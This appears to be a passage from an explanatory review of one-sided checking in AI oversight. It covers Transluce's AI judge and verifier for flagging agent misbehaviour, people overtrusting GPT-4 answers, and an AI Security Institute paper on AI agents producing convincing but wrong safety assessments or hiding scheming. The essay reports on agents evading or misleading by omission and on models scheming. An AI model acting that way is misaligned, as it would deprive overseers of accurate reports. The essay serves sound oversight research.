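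Transluce particularly wanted to avoid false accusations in the severe category. While refining the judge's instructions, its researchers had another model sceptically check every case marked severe. This model wrote the strongest argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions.

This applies consider-the-opposite to an AI reviewer, but in only one direction. Nobody had a model write the strongest case that an agent had misbehaved in a session the judge had passed. Transluce doesn't report how many verdicts the verifier overturned or how many severe cases the judge missed, so the counts below are invented. Suppose 100 of 5,000 sessions are severe. The judge flags 80 of them, along with 60 that are not severe. The verifier then clears 50 of the 60 false alarms, but also 5 of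 the 80 severe cases.

| | Severe cases found | Severe cases missed | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80 | 20 | 60 | 2.8% |
| Recheck the severe flags | 75 | 25 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Also recheck the milder flags | 87 | 13 | 15 | 2.0% |

The recheck raises the share of accusations that are correct from 57% to 88%. But the verifier never sees the 20 cases of misbehaviour that the judge missed, and it wrongly rejects five that the judge caught. Because the recheck can only lower the reported rate of misbehaviour, it would be a useful check on a critic who wanted a high rate, but it would suit a developer who wanted a low one.

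Rechecking everything would be expensive, and a random sample of the other sessions would contain very few severe cases. It would be better to recheck the sessions where missed cases are likely, such as the 12.8% of public sessions (about 640 in 5,000) in which Transluce's judge found milder evasion. The last row of the table assumes that a second verifier argues that those sessions are severe, finds 12 of the missed cases and adds 5 false alarms.

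Transluce's process was less one-sided than a simple recheck. The researchers compared the judge's labels with their own on a small set of sessions, which could have revealed missed cases, and a change to the judge's instructions affects every session. But Transluce also instructed the judge to treat anything unknown as not severe, and says it was hard to catch agents that misled people by omission, so the published rates may well be too low.

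### People who check an AI's answers

A person checking a model's work may trust the model too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each, then read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final answer. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their checking.

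The list didn't help. Participants who had it got 73% right, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by doing no research and always agreeing with it. Experts looked at the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggested questions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

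People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. That can be a reasonable argument in a single case. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes 20% of wrong answers but never casts doubt on a right one. Then:

P(right | nothing found) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.79

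But someone reasoning this way would lose confidence in wrong answers on average. Their confidence would rise to 79% for four-fifths of those answers and fall to zero for the rest, for an average of 63%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. They may have started with too little trust in GPT-4, in which case some of the increase was a fair correction. They also moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they learned something from the research. Still, an evaluator who looks for errors in an AI-written report and finds none should ask how likely they were to find one if it was there.

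### Arguments written by a model

In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer similar questions while talking to an older model, GPT-3.5. Half of them also read short model-written arguments for each of the two answers. This half got 73% right, and those who only talked to the model got 69%. The model alone got 75%, significantly better than the second group but not the first. The arguments may have helped people a little, but not enough to do better than the model.

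These participants worked alone. An AI devil's advocate in a group might behave differently from a human one, because it doesn't risk a promotion by attacking a result the project leader likes. But a group could discount it as readily as Nemeth's participants discounted an assigned human critic. *Amplifying Minority Voices* proposes having the AI voice a quiet member's real objections, which may be more promising. No 2026 experiment seems to have tested whether an AI critic helps a human group find errors in a result the group likes.

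### Safety assessments that look convincing

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, consider in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* what could happen if AI agents took over the research meant to keep later AI systems safe. They argue that even if the agents were not secretly trying to sabotage the work, they could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe.

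They start with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how much a test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour elsewhere. Training on human approval teaches agents to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later results expose such errors, but here a wrong assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before that happens.

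Studies can also share errors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and each of ten studies has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption, in which case each has an 80% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the model is scheming. The same ten results then leave about a 9% chance of scheming.

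Copies of one model share their training and probably many of their blind spots, so when dissent is assigned, ten copies told to criticise a score may be little more useful than one. A team would do better to use models from different developers and to include a person who knows the test, though Bowkis and colleagues point out that people share biases too.

The paper argues that the danger exists but does not measure it, and there are reasons to think it may be smaller. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, published before the paper, argues that much of this research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Some readers have also objected that people will know AI-written research contains errors and give it less weight. That would protect them from false reassurance, but they would also discount a lot of sound work. *Automated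 Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports success on problems that benchmarks can measure but acknowledges, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that this may not extend to open-ended research.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would help settle the matter. One team would have an agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team would use AI to try to find them. If some of the errors made a system look dangerous and others made it look safe, the experiment would also measure the scrutiny gap.

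### Convenient conclusions

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones, and ideally more strictly. It also says honesty includes "refusing to deceive yourself". Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether Claude meets these aims.

A trial with planted errors needs tens of thousands of reviews to detect a small gap, and these would be much easier to get from a model than from people. Researchers would have to tell the model which result its developer hopes for. They would also need to plant many different errors, because thousands of reviews of the same ten would mostly show how the model handles those ten.
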